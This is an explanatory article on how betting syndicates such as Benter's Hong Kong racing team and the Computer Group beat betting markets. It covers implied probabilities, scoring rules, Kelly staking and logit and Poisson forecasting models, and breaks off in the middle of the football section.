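# How superhuman forecasting advantages emerge, are detected and fade: betting syndicates and AI forecasters

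## What does it mean to forecast better than a market?

In a betting market, people stake money on the outcome of an uncertain event, such as a horse race, a football match, an election or next month's inflation figure. Anyone can read the prices as probabilities, and over many events those probabilities tend to be good. The market price is therefore a demanding standard for a forecaster. It is also a practical one, because someone with better probabilities than the market's can, under the right conditions, win money from other bettors.

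Since the 1980s, a few syndicates, teams that pool money, data and models to bet professionally, have forecast better than the market. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008) describes one method for doing so, which combined a computer model of each race with the crowd's own estimates. AI systems that forecast events now face the same standard. Much of the confusion in judging either kind of forecaster comes from treating "more accurate than the market" and "able to profit from the market" as the same thing, when a forecaster can be either one without the other.

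### Reading a price as a probability

The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 20 cents, a buyer breaks even in the long run if the event happens one time in five, so the price corresponds to a probability of 20%. Racing odds can also be converted to probabilities. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, use the example of a $7 bet at odds of 4-to-1 against, which either wins $28 or loses the $7. This is equivalent to buying 35 contracts at 20 cents each. In general, odds of n-to-m against correspond to a probability of m/(n+m) (Kakushadze, 2014, *Phynance*). Decimal odds of D, which give the total paid back per unit staked, correspond to 1/D.

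Real odds also include the bookmaker's margin. *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) uses the standard American price for a two-sided bet, at which the customer risks $1.10 to win $1. A bet on either side must win 1.10/2.10 = 52.4% of the time to break even, so the break-even rates for the two sides add up to 104.8%. The extra 4.8% is the margin. Removing it, usually by dividing each rate by the total, gives the **implied probability**, which here is 50% for each side.

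The same step works with more outcomes. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) reproduces the odds on a football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025: 1.93 for Germany, 4.3 for Italy and 3.9 for the draw. The inverses add up to 100.7%, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 51.4%, 23.1% and 25.5%.

Dividing by the total assumes that the margin falls evenly on every outcome, but often it doesn't. Bets on unlikely outcomes ("longshots") tend to lose more per unit staked than bets on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. The psychologist Richard Griffith documented it at American racetracks in 1949. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found it on Kalshi, an American prediction market, where buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Estimates of the bias depend heavily on how purchases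 are grouped and weighted. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket, another prediction market, lost 19.3 cents per dollar when all the money was pooled, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. When related contracts were grouped by event and each event was weighted equally, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. More elaborate conversions try to correct for the bias. For example, *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) fits a power law between inverse odds and probabilities. Simple division gives a reasonable first estimate, but it can mislead for very cheap contracts and very long odds.

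### Who loses when a forecaster wins

In **pool betting** (parimutuel betting), all stakes go into one pot, the operator keeps a fixed share called the **takeout**, and the winners divide the rest. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, gives the example of $1,000 in bets with a 10% takeout, which leaves $900 for the winners. If $450 was bet on the winning horse, each of those dollars returns $2. The bets themselves determine the odds, and a horse's share of the pool is its implied probability. The operator collects the same takeout whichever horse wins, so a skilled bettor's profit comes from the other bettors.

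A **bookmaker** offers fixed odds and takes the other side of each bet. Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, found that bookmakers take large positions on outcomes rather than adjusting their odds until liabilities are equal on both sides. In his account, they predict games better than their customers do and set prices to exploit the customers' biases. Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, likewise argue that bookmakers maximise profit and do not try to minimise risk. If a team has a 20% chance of winning but its supporters believe it has a 30% chance, they will accept odds far below the fair ones, so the bookmaker offers lower odds on that team.

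How much bookmakers earn from such biases is less settled. In 1,139 Major League Baseball games, Dmochowski found that the public leaned heavily towards favourites but detected no matching distortion in the prices, and the margin earned was about what balanced books would have produced. His formula does show exactly what an informed customer costs. Let φ be the profit on a winning unit bet (0.909 at the standard American price) and Q the expected share of all money that sits on the losing side. The bookmaker's expected profit per unit staked is

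(1 + φ)Q − φ.

When half the money is on the losing side, the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of everything staked. It breaks even when that share, Q, is 47.6%. If customers become good enough to put 55% of their money on winners, Q falls to 45% and the bookmaker loses 5% of everything staked.

On a **betting exchange**, customers bet against each other. In Whelan's example from Betfair, the largest exchange, Jim stakes £1 on Italy at odds of 4.3, and Alice, who offered the bet, puts up £3.30. Betfair holds the £4.30 and pays it to the winner, minus a commission, typically 2% of the winnings in recent years. If Jim is a superb forecaster, his profits come from Alice rather than Betfair.

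A **prediction market** is an exchange for contracts that pay either $1 or nothing, which traders can usually resell before the event. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi market on whether monthly American inflation would exceed 0.3% in April 2025. It offered Yes at 32 cents and No at 72 cents, so buying both would cost $1.04 for a certain $1. That gap partly protects the people who post standing offers, many of them professional market makers, from better-informed traders. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed traders do impose costs on market makers. Other traders cover those costs, because they systematically overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No. A good forecaster may therefore win money directly from a professional, who recovers much of it from casual buyers of Yes.

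A bookmaker has a direct reason to get rid of a customer who forecasts too well. The operators of pools and exchanges have a weaker reason. They still collect their charges when such a customer wins, but the losing customers may eventually leave.

### A better forecast that loses money

In a pool with a 17% takeout, suppose 20% of the money is bet on one horse. If it wins, its backers share 83% of the pool, so each unit staked returns 0.83/0.20 = 4.15. A bettor who backs the horse breaks even only if it wins 1/4.15, or 24.1%, of the time.

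Now suppose the horse's true chance is 23% and one bettor knows this, while the crowd's figure is 20%. The bettor has the better forecast but would still lose about 4.6% on average, because each unit staked on the horse returns only 0.23 × 4.15 = 0.95. At a true chance of 26%, the same bet would gain 7.9% on average. The bettor's **edge** is this expected profit per unit staked, at the prices on offer and after all charges. In this pool, backing a horse has a positive edge only if the horse is more than 1/0.83, or about 1.2, times as likely to win as the crowd's money implies.

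The venue's charge matters as much as the forecast. The table below compares venues, holding the implied probability at 20% and the true chance at 23%.

| Venue | Charge in this example | Chance needed to break even | Expected return at a true chance of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 17% takeout | 24.1% | −4.6% |
| Bookmaker | 4.8% margin, spread evenly | 21.0% | +9.8% |
| Betting exchange | 2% of winnings | 20.3% | +13.2% |
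| Prediction market | Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer, up to April 2025 | 21.1% | +8.9% |

These returns are somewhat overstated for the cheaper venues, because bookmakers tend to load more of the margin onto longshots, and the exchange and prediction market figures ignore the gap between buying and selling prices. Errors of this size are also likely to be rarer where betting is cheap. Nobody can make money in the pool by correcting the horse's probability from 20% to 23%, so the mistake can last indefinitely, whereas bettors on the exchange can profit by correcting it.

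### Scoring a forecast without betting

Forecasters who never bet still need a measure of quality. The most intuitive is **calibration**, which means that about 20% of the events a forecaster gives a probability near 20% should happen. Aldous and Bruss point out that a forecaster can partly repair poor calibration by keeping records. If only 15% of the "20%" events occur, the forecaster can answer 15% next time. But calibration alone doesn't show much skill, because someone who knows nothing about horses can be perfectly calibrated by giving every horse in every ten-horse race a 10% chance.

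The **Brier score** also rewards distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. The **logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is 0 and all others are negative, though some authors flip the sign. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces the logarithmic score to a 1952 proposal by Good.

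Suppose it rains on four days out of five, and three forecasters each give the same probability of rain every day.

| Probability of rain given each day | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 |
| 80% | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 99% | 0.196 | −0.929 |

The calibrated forecaster, at 80%, scores best on both measures. The forecaster who answers 50% does worst on the Brier score, but the overconfident forecaster does worst on the logarithmic score because it penalises the miss on the single dry day much more heavily. A forecaster who had given rain a 100% chance would have had a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

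One might object that nobody ever learns the true probability of a unique event, so there is nothing to score against. Aldous and Bruss answer this with a little algebra. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so over enough questions the difference between two forecasters' scores shows whose probabilities were closer to the true ones, even though no one can observe the true probabilities. The difference can be small. For the horse with a true chance of 23%, the informed bettor's expected score is 0.1771 and the crowd's is 0.1780.

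### Accuracy and edge are different quantities

The logarithmic score has an exact link to money. Kelly staking, named after a 1956 paper by John Kelly, sizes bets so as to maximise the long-run growth rate of the bettor's bank. For someone who stakes this way, *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes, the gap between the bettor's logarithmic score and the bookmaker's equals the logarithm of the factor by which the bank has multiplied. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for sequential decision making, gives the expected growth per bet at fair odds as

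Σ p\*(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where p\* is the true probability of each outcome x, p the bettor's estimate and q the market's. Growth is positive when the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, with this formula as the measure of closeness. For the 23% horse without any takeout it comes to 0.0027 per race, enough to double the bank in about 255 such races. With the 17% takeout, the right stake on the horse is zero.

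So a more accurate forecaster can have no edge. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove that a bettor can also profit systematically from a model that is less accurate than the market. Suppose the market offers even money on a team, implying a 50% chance of winning, when the true chance is 55% and the model estimates 70%. The model is off by 15 points and the market by 5, but a bettor who follows the model still backs the correct side, and a small fixed stake earns 10% on average.

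Hubáček and Šír's explanation is that a bookmaker has to quote a price on every match, whereas a bettor chooses which prices to accept. The bettor needs a model whose errors differ from the market's, so that it tends to disagree with the market where the market is wrong. They therefore propose training models to be less correlated with the market, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate.

The bad model's forecasts earn money in small fixed stakes, but they would ruin a bettor who used them to size stakes. A Kelly bettor who believed the 70% would stake 40% of the bank on the match. At a true chance of 55%, the formula above gives a growth rate of about −0.045 per bet.

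### Three yardsticks for "superhuman"

Calling a system a superhuman forecaster can mean that it beats the best individuals, the best human teams, or the market price. The usual benchmark for individuals is superforecasters, people with top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Teams can do better than their members by dividing up research and averaging out individual errors, and betting syndicates add data and models. The market price reflects the bets of many people, possibly including those same individuals and teams.

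The price is usually the hardest of the three to beat, mainly because of that last possibility. A superforecaster or syndicate that disagrees with the price can bet against it, and the bets push the price towards their estimate. Beating the price then means improving on an estimate that already reflects what they and the other traders know. This can work even if the crowd as a whole forecasts poorly. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite research on Polymarket that identified a small group of persistently skilled traders, whose trading is associated with more accurate prices afterwards.

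Prices also become more accurate over time. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average error on Kalshi shrank each day as a market approached its close, and fell steeply on the last day. The **closing price**, the last one before an event starts or a market shuts, is therefore much harder to beat than a price from a week earlier, and comparing a new forecast with an old price is not very informative. Matching the price also shows little skill, since anyone can copy it. The useful measure is **information beyond the price**, which is how much accuracy improves when the forecast is combined with the price instead of using the price alone.

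Market prices vary in quality. Half of the Kalshi contracts in the same study attracted less than about $9,000 in total stakes, so traders had little to gain from careful research. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accurate prices either, since the favourite-longshot bias persisted in the busiest fifth of contracts. Many questions that matter to governments or companies have no market at all, so forecasts on them can only be compared with those of the best people and teams.

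## How did a computer model come to beat the Hong Kong racing crowd?

Bill Benter and Alan Woods were professional blackjack players before they bet on horses. Benter had left an American college to count cards in Las Vegas, and he joined a team led by Woods, a former insurance actuary from Australia. Around 1984 a detective agency put both men on a blacklist it sent to casinos, so they needed another game. Benter later described what followed in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* (2018). The reporter checked his account where possible against documents and interviews with dozens of other people.

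They chose Hong Kong for the size of its betting pools. By the 1990s the city's 5.5 million or so people were betting roughly $10 billion a year on horses, more than the whole United States. The Hong Kong Jockey Club had a monopoly, ran both racecourses and kept about 17% of the money bet, so a horse was worth backing only if it was more than about 1.2 times as likely to win as the crowd's bets implied.

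### A statistical model of a race

The method came from an academic paper. In 1986 Ruth Bolton and Randall Chapman published *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, which applied a **multinomial logit model** to 200 American races. The model gives each horse a score V, a weighted sum of its measured characteristics:

V = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

It then turns the scores into chances of winning:

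chance of horse i = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum runs over every horse in the race. Only differences in score matter. A horse whose score is 0.69 above a rival's is twice as likely to win, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The chances always add up to 100%, and a strong new entrant lowers everyone else's. To find the weights b, the researcher searches for the values that make the winners of past races, taken together, as probable as possible.

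The characteristics were ordinary facts from the racing pages. Sung and Johnson (2007) reused the set in *Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models*: speed ratings from recent races, starting position, weight carried, prize money per race, the horse's career win rate, whether it was trying a much longer distance, and the jockey's record.

Two hundred races is a small sample, so Bolton and Chapman counted each race as up to three. They reasoned that if the winner had not run, the second horse would have won, and if neither had run, the third would have. They ignored the order below third place because a jockey with no chance of prize money has little reason to push for seventh instead of eighth. Sung and Johnson add that the jockey may even have a reason to hold back, since a poor finish conceals the horse's ability and improves the odds next time.

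Making money from the probabilities was harder than estimating them. A summary by the blogger cyda (2020), also titled *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, lists the returns from several betting rules. A rule that maximised expected profit, assuming the model was right, lost an average of 39.5% per race because modest errors in the probabilities led to badly wrong bets. A rule that maximised long-run growth lost 14.1%. When the researchers kept bets small by resetting the bank to $1,000 before every race, the loss fell to 6.4% over 50 races.

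Returns turned positive only after Bolton and Chapman added two filters, one requiring a high estimated return and the other excluding longshots. They tried nine cut-offs for the first filter and 26 for the second, so a lucky combination could easily have produced the profit. They cautiously wrote that the strategy "appears to offer the promise of positive expected returns".

### From a lost stake to a $50 million season

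Benter found the paper in a university library in Las Vegas, taught himself statistics and learned to program. Woods moved to Hong Kong in 1984 and sent back yearbooks with the results of thousands of races. Two typists spent nine months entering the results into a database. Benter followed in September 1985 with three IBM computers in his luggage. The early program sometimes produced bizarre predictions, and Woods, who had studied local racing for a year, corrected them by hand. By the summer of 1986 the partners had lost $120,000 of their $150,000.

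Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Benter found the paper before that first season, but the journal published it in August 1986, after the season had ended. Benter may have seen an earlier version, or he may have found the paper later than he remembers. If he found it later, the first season's losses are weak evidence of how well the logit model worked.

Woods was willing to put in more money if he could have 90% of the partnership. Benter refused, and they split in 1986. (*Super-punter lived life others only dream about*, Aitken's obituary of Woods, dates the split to the early 1990s, but the 1986 date comes with much more detail and fits better with Benter's return on his own.) Before leaving, Benter added a line of code that would disable the program after a certain date, though he knew Woods could easily find it. Woods hired programmers and mathematicians to develop the code and was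 soon making money. Benter spent two years running a blackjack team in Atlantic City while working on the model in his spare time, and returned to Hong Kong in September 1988 with a few hundred thousand dollars.

| Season | Benter's result | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | Lost $120,000, jointly with Woods | First version, corrected by hand |
| 1988–89 | Won about $600,000 | Rebuilt, with about 20 factors at the start |
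| 1989–90 | Small loss | Further factors under test |
| 1990–91 | Won about $3 million | Public odds added |
| 1996–97 | Won more than $50 million | Many more factors, much larger stakes |

Benter considers adding the public odds his most important innovation. The dollar figures alone can't establish this, because they rest partly on his memory, a single season involves a lot of luck, and his stakes grew along with his bank. He also gained a faster way to bet. At first he employed people to phone in wagers at eight a minute, but from about 1992 the Jockey Club let him connect his computers directly to a betting terminal, until it suspended his account in June 1997. The accuracy tests he published in 1994, in the paper reprinted in 2008, are better evidence for the value of the public odds.

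### Choosing and testing the factors

The first stage of Benter's method is a logit model like Bolton and Chapman's, with more and better factors. He calls it the fundamental model because it uses facts about the horses and leaves out the betting. Some factors describe a horse's current condition, such as its age, its recent results and the time since its last race. The model corrects past performances for things like the strength of the opposition or the weight carried. Other factors cover the day's race, including the jockey and the starting position, and whether the distance suits the horse.

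People had to create some of this information themselves. Bob Moore, a New Zealander associated with the two teams, watched films of old races to find horses that would have done better if a rival hadn't bumped or blocked them. A sixth-place finish could then count for more than it appeared to. Anyone could watch the films, but few bettors would do it for every runner and record the results in a form a model could use.

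A model with many factors can fit past races very well by picking up coincidences that will not recur. Modellers guard against this with **out-of-sample testing**, estimating the weights on one group of races and judging the predictions on a separate group. A plausible idea can easily fail. Benter once suspected that temperature affected how individual horses ran, so he travelled to an archive in south-west England and copied out years of Hong Kong weather records. The records did not improve the predictions, but the number of days since a horse's last race did.

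### A bias that calibration hides

A model can pass the usual tests and still lose money. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 horses a 20% chance of winning, and 200 of them win, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the public gives half of these horses a 15% chance and the other half a 25% chance, and that 85 of the first 500 win (17%) and 115 of the second 500 win (23%).

A bettor who trusts the model backs only the first group, because those horses look underpriced. With a 17% takeout, the bettor expects to gain 10.7% on these bets but loses 5.9%, because the horses actually win 17% of the time. The model's errors cancel out over all 1,000 horses, but the bettor has picked the half on which the model was too optimistic.

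These numbers are invented, but Benter found the same pattern in his own data. Where the model and the public disagreed, horses won at a rate between the two estimates, closer to the public's. One likely reason is that some bettors know things that no database contains, such as how a horse has looked in training that week. Betting on the largest disagreements makes the problem worse, because it picks out the model's mistakes as readily as the public's.

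Hubáček and Šír showed that a model less accurate than the market can still make money with small fixed stakes, but a high takeout makes that harder. When the operator keeps 17% of the pool, a horse's chance of winning must be well above the public's estimate for a bet on it to break even, and a model that exaggerates its disagreements with the public will recommend many bets that lose money on average.

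### Combining the model with the odds

Benter's solution is a second logit model with only two inputs, the logarithms of the two estimates. If f is the fundamental model's probability for a horse and p is the public's, the combined chance is proportional to

exp(a ln f + b ln p),

which is the same as fᵃ × pᵇ. Dividing by the total for all the horses in the race makes the chances add up to 100%. The weights a and b come from past races, by the same search for the values that make the actual winners most probable. If the model contains nothing that the public doesn't already know, a should come out near zero. If the public's odds add nothing to the model, b should.

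Take an invented race with three horses, and suppose that past results have given a = 0.4 and b = 0.6.

| Horse | Public's estimate (p) | Model's estimate (f) | f^0.4 × p^0.6 | Combined chance | Expected return, 17% takeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.457 | 46.4% | −23.0% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 0.279 | 28.3% | −21.8% |
| C | 20% | 35% | 0.250 | 25.4% | +5.3% |

Horse C is still worth backing, but only just. Each unit staked on it returns 4.15 if it wins, so the edge would be 45% if the model's own estimate of a 35% chance of winning were right. The combined estimate reduces that edge to 5.3%. The difference matters even more for the size of the bet. A bettor using Kelly staking would put 14.4% of the bank on C with the model's figure, but only 1.7% with the combined one. If the combined figure is right, repeatedly betting the larger stake shrinks the bank by about 2% per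 bet in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected return.

The weights depend on the market and the quality of the model. For races at Wolverhampton in England, Sung and Johnson estimated a weight of 0.14 for a model built on Bolton and Chapman's variables, against 0.78 for the closing odds. With those weights, C's chance would be 22.8%, below the 24.1% needed to break even, so there would be no bet.

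The weights must be estimated on races that the model wasn't fitted on. A model looks better on the races used to fit it, so reusing them would make its weight, a, too high. Sung and Johnson therefore fitted their model on 555 races and estimated the weights on a separate 555. Bettors also can't know the final odds until betting closes, so Benter suggested using the odds from a minute or two before the start. The slow analysis of the horses can be finished hours earlier, leaving only a quick calculation for those last minutes.

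A simpler approach would be to put the public's odds into the first model as one more factor. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (2015) does this, combining the log of the public's probabilities with two factors from a commercial source. But the odds already reflect most of the other facts about a horse, and this overlap makes the estimated weights unstable. When Sung and Johnson tried the one-step version, the weight on a horse's latest speed rating turned slightly negative, meaning that a faster rating lowered the horse's estimated chance of winning.

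They then tested both versions on 565 later races. Bets based on the two-step model returned 17.53%, against 0.96% for the one-step model. This favours Benter's method, but the returns overstate what a bettor could have earned because they were calculated from closing odds, which aren't known until betting ends. The test also covered only one course and a small number of races.

The combined chances can also be used for bets on several horses at once. To estimate the chance that A wins and C comes second, the simplest rule multiplies A's chance of winning by C's chance of winning a race without A. In the example this is 0.464 × 0.254/(0.283 + 0.254), or about 22%. Research cited in *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* found that this rule overestimates favourites' chances, and the paper's own version raises the probabilities for each place to a power estimated separately for that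 place.

Bets that combine several races can turn small disagreements with the public into an edge. Suppose the public underestimates one horse's chance by a factor of 1.1 in each of three races. At a 17% takeout, that factor has to exceed 1.2 for a bet to be profitable, so none of the three horses is worth backing alone. A single bet on all three to win is underpriced by a factor of 1.1³, or 1.33, and pays the takeout only once. Operators often take a larger share of these pools, which reduces the advantage. In 1997, Benter's team won a large jackpot on one such bet, the Triple Trio, which requires picking the first three horses in each of three races.

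### What the model added to the odds

To measure accuracy, Benter used a **pseudo-R²**, which rescales the logarithmic score. Let L be the sum, over all races, of the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the winner. Then

pseudo-R² = 1 − L(forecast) / L(equal chances).

A forecast that gives every horse in a race the same chance scores 0, and one that always names the winner with certainty scores 1. The public's odds scored 0.1218, the fundamental model 0.1245 and the two combined 0.1396.

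The model beat the public by only 0.0027, while the combination of the two beat the public by 0.0178, more than six times as much. The model and the public made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

The difference of 0.0178 between the two scores has a small effect in any one race. In a race with ten runners, equal chances would give the winner 10%. A score of 0.1218 corresponds to giving it 13.2% (a geometric average over many races), and 0.1396 corresponds to 13.8%. But a Kelly bettor's gains compound from race to race. Without a takeout, and if the bets had no effect on the odds, the bank would double about every 17 races.

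Benter compared the combined selections of 48 newspaper tipsters with a simple model's forecasts. On their own, the two did about equally well, with the tipsters scoring 0.1014 and the model 0.1016. The public's odds scored 0.1237. Adding the tipsters' selections to the odds raised that score to 0.1239, while adding the model's forecasts raised it to 0.1327.

| Forecast | Score alone | Score combined with the public's odds | Gain over the odds alone | Ten-runner races to double a bank, with no takeout |
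|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tipsters | 0.1014 | 0.1239 | 0.0002 | about 1,500 |
| Simple model | 0.1016 | 0.1327 | 0.0090 | about 33 |
| Benter's fuller model | 0.1245 | 0.1396 | 0.0178 | about 17 |

The tipsters were competent, but the betting public reads newspapers, so the odds already reflected whatever the tipsters knew. They may also have judged horses much as their readers did. In any case, a gain of 0.0002 is hard to distinguish from zero, since adding an input to a fitted model almost always improves the fit a little.

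The simple model was clearly worse than the public when used alone, but it contained a good deal of information that the public had missed. An edge depends on information that the price doesn't already reflect, and a forecaster's standalone accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has any. The same test, which combines the forecaster's estimates with the market's, works for any forecaster in any market, provided the combination is scored on races or questions that were not used to fit it.

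For Sung and Johnson's English races, the likelihoods they report imply that adding the model to the odds raised the score by only about 0.002, roughly a ninth of Benter's gain. With so small an improvement, luck probably contributed to the 17.53% return. The comparison also suggests that much of Benter's advantage came from the years he spent on better factors, since the formula for combining the estimates was the same.

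### Five seasons of betting

Benter reported results from five seasons of real betting, at about 470 races a season, and four were profitable. The average takeout was 19%, above the usual 17% for Hong Kong, as one would expect if some of the money went into bets on several horses. The results seem to match the seasons he later described to Bloomberg Businessweek, with the one small loss in 1989–90. A bettor with a real edge could therefore still lose money over several hundred races.

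These figures come from Benter himself. The best support for them is that Woods, betting separately with a descendant of the same program, made $10 million in 1994–95. Woods left a fortune that Aitken puts at more than US$600 million. His success isn't a fully independent test, because the two teams shared their origins and some people worked for both, but it makes luck an unlikely explanation for either team's results.

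The basic information was public. Sung and Johnson used variables that had been in print since 1986 to study races run up to August 2000. Starting position and a horse's average speed rating over its last four races still helped to predict winners, even after allowing for the odds. The jockey's record, which is easier to look up, added little. Average speed takes some calculation, and Sung and Johnson suggest that bettors neglect facts they have to work out for themselves. That explanation fits starting position less well, because courses normally publish it the day before. Benter expected profits to shrink as more computer teams arrived, and his own growing stakes were already moving the odds against him.

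## Where else have betting models won, and where have they failed?

Hong Kong suited a computer team unusually well. Benter and Woods had data that nobody else had compiled, hundreds of races a season, a crowd of ordinary racegoers to bet against, an operator that accepted very large bets, and almost no competition. Perhaps a dozen people knew that software was beating the races, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Teams elsewhere seem to have won without some of these five advantages, which suggests that Hong Kong was not a one-off, but the evidence for their profits is mostly weaker.

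### College sports in the 1980s

Michael Kent tested nuclear reactor designs for Westinghouse in the 1970s. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Sports Betting Revolution Started With a Nuclear Engineer* (2026) says he was probably the first person to bet on sports using a computer. He first analysed his company's softball team, then college football. By 1979, according to The Daily Beast's *The Godfathers of Sports Betting*, he had a program built on seven years of data, and he left for Las Vegas to bet full-time.

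Kent bet against the **point spread**, the margin by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. If the spread is six points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the team wins by more than six. Bets on either side are normally offered at the standard American price, so a bettor must win 52.4% of them to break even. Kent's program calculated its own spread for each game and looked for large differences from the bookmakers' spread. Its inputs included home advantage, common opponents and travel distance, according to *The Computer Group*, an online retelling by mustbemoose that draws on earlier articles.

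FBI affidavits describe a scale from zero to nine for how heavily to bet on each game, and a small change in the spread could change the rating a lot. In one 1985 example, a bet on West Texas State was rated seven with a nine-point start, six with 8½ points and four with eight.

Like Benter, Kent started by losing money, about $40,000 in his first football season. He then partnered with Ivan Mindlin, a surgeon and heavy gambler, who placed the bets through a national network that included people with no visible connection to him. Billy Walters, a professional gambler, joined in late 1984. The operation became known as the Computer Group.

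It found its good bets in college games. Sports Illustrated's *Using Your Computer For Fun And Profit* (1986) reports that Mindlin rarely bet on professional football because "the line is too good". There are many more college teams than professional ones, so bookmakers probably had less time to study each college team. The retelling by mustbemoose adds that the spreads became less accurate because the FBI arrested Bob Martin, who had set the main Las Vegas line for over a decade. That is plausible, but the retelling gives no data on the spreads.

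The table converts four claims about the group's results to a common scale, assuming that every bet was placed at the standard price.

| Claim | Profit per dollar staked | Share of bets won | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won 60% to 65% of bets | 14.5% to 24.1% | 60% to 65% | The group's reputation |
| $3 million on $23 million staked, 1983 college football | 13.0% | 59.2% | Kent |
| $14 million on $135 million staked, 1980–85 | 10.4% | 57.8% | One set of ledgers, quoted second-hand |
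| $25 million in one year | Unknown | Unknown | A confidential FBI source |

If the last claim is right, the group made more profit in one year than the ledgers show over five. Both figures could be true, because Mindlin ran offices that Kent didn't know about, but neither was audited. A return of around 10% is believable in a market where no one had used a computer to bet before, but the total profit is unknown.

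The group also made some of its money by moving the spread. Sports Illustrated describes one case in which the group bet on Southern Methodist University early in the week until the spread went from six points to eight. It then bet twice as much on the opponent, Texas A&M, at eight, which was the bet it had wanted all along. The profit from such a bet overstates how well the model forecast the game.

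The FBI raided the group in January 1985, suspecting it of illegal bookmaking. Prosecutors charged Walters in 1990, and he was acquitted a year later (German, *Walters is betting he'll win once again*). The investigation is good evidence that the group was real and bet on a huge scale. But the charges concerned how the group placed its bets, so the acquittal provides little evidence of how much it won.

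For years, it was unclear even who had created the model. Sports Illustrated credited Mindlin and never mentioned Kent. The crime writer Dan Moldea, who interviewed Mindlin in the 1980s, still calls Mindlin the group's mastermind and founder.

### Thin margins in pools around the world

Zeljko Ranogajec, an Australian who also started as a card counter and worked with Woods in the 1980s, took computer betting to racing pools in many countries. Very little is public about his models. Crikey reports that the Australian tax office pointed to three companies his syndicate had set up for statistical analysis and other services. Standardbred Canada's *Meet The World's Biggest Bettor* repeats industry talk of 30 to 100 staff analysing horses' form.

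*Turning gambling silver into tax gold?* (Tretola, 2013) gives the syndicate's reported profit as A$50 million a year on about A$2 billion of bets. That is 2.5% of the money staked, a quarter of the rate in the Computer Group's ledgers. Much of the profit may have come from **rebates**, the part of the takeout that operators return to their largest customers. In an example from Aitken's *Rebates have a sting in the tail*, a bettor stakes $100 million and loses $5 million on the bets, but finishes $5 million ahead after the rebate.

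A bettor in that position still has to forecast well. In a pool with a 17% takeout, spreading money as the crowd does would lose $17 million of the $100 million. To lose only $5 million, the bettor must find horses that are on average 1.14 times as likely to win as the crowd's money implies. Making a profit without a rebate would require more than 1.2 times, but a rebate worth 10% of stakes, as in Aitken's example, lowers the requirement to 1.08. Ranogajec could therefore have made a fortune with a model that would have lost money on Benter's terms.

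The tax dispute is better evidence of how much he bet than of how much he made. The tax office's audit of 2006 returns found turnover above A$2.4 billion, whereas the figure of A$50 million in annual profit comes from a newspaper. Tretola also reports that the office argued he owed about A$900 million in unpaid tax, which is 18 years of the reported profit. Penalties and interest could hardly account for all of that, so either the profits were much larger or the office was counting something other than net winnings. The two sides settled confidentially in 2012, before a court ruled.

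Pool operators' accounts support the general picture. Tasmanian Times' *Tote's terrible return* reports that turnover at the state-owned Tote Tasmania rose 135% after 2005 to A$756 million, and that experts attributed the rise largely to rebates and commissions for international bettors. The operator's after-tax profit for the year was only A$6.9 million.

### A model of football scores

The best-known published model for football (soccer) is in *Modelling Association Football Scores and Inefficiencies in the Football Betting Market*, which the British statisticians Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published in 1997. It gives each team an attack rating and a defence rating, where a higher defence rating means the team concedes more. The expected goals for the two sides are

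λ = home attack × away defence × home advantage

μ = away attack × home defence.

The number of goals each side scores then follows a **Poisson distribution**, the standard model for counts of events that occur at a steady average rate. The chance that the home side scores x goals and the away side y is

τ(x, y) × (e^−λ λ^x / x!) × (e^−μ μ^y / y!).

Without the first term, τ, the two scores would be independent. Dixon and Coles found that the assumption of independence fits low-scoring matches poorly, so τ adjusts the probabilities of four results and equals 1 for the rest. This term depends on a single number, ρ, which the researcher estimates from past matches. A negative ρ makes 0–0 and 1–1 more likely, and 1–0 and 0–1 less likely.

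Suppose λ is 1.5, μ is 1.0 and ρ is −0.1.

| Result | Factor τ | Chance without τ | Chance with τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − λμρ = 1.15 | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μρ = 0.90 | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| 0–1 | 1 + λρ = 0.85 | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 1–1 | 1 − ρ = 1.10 | 12.3% | 13.5% |
| Any draw | | 26.0% | 28.4% |

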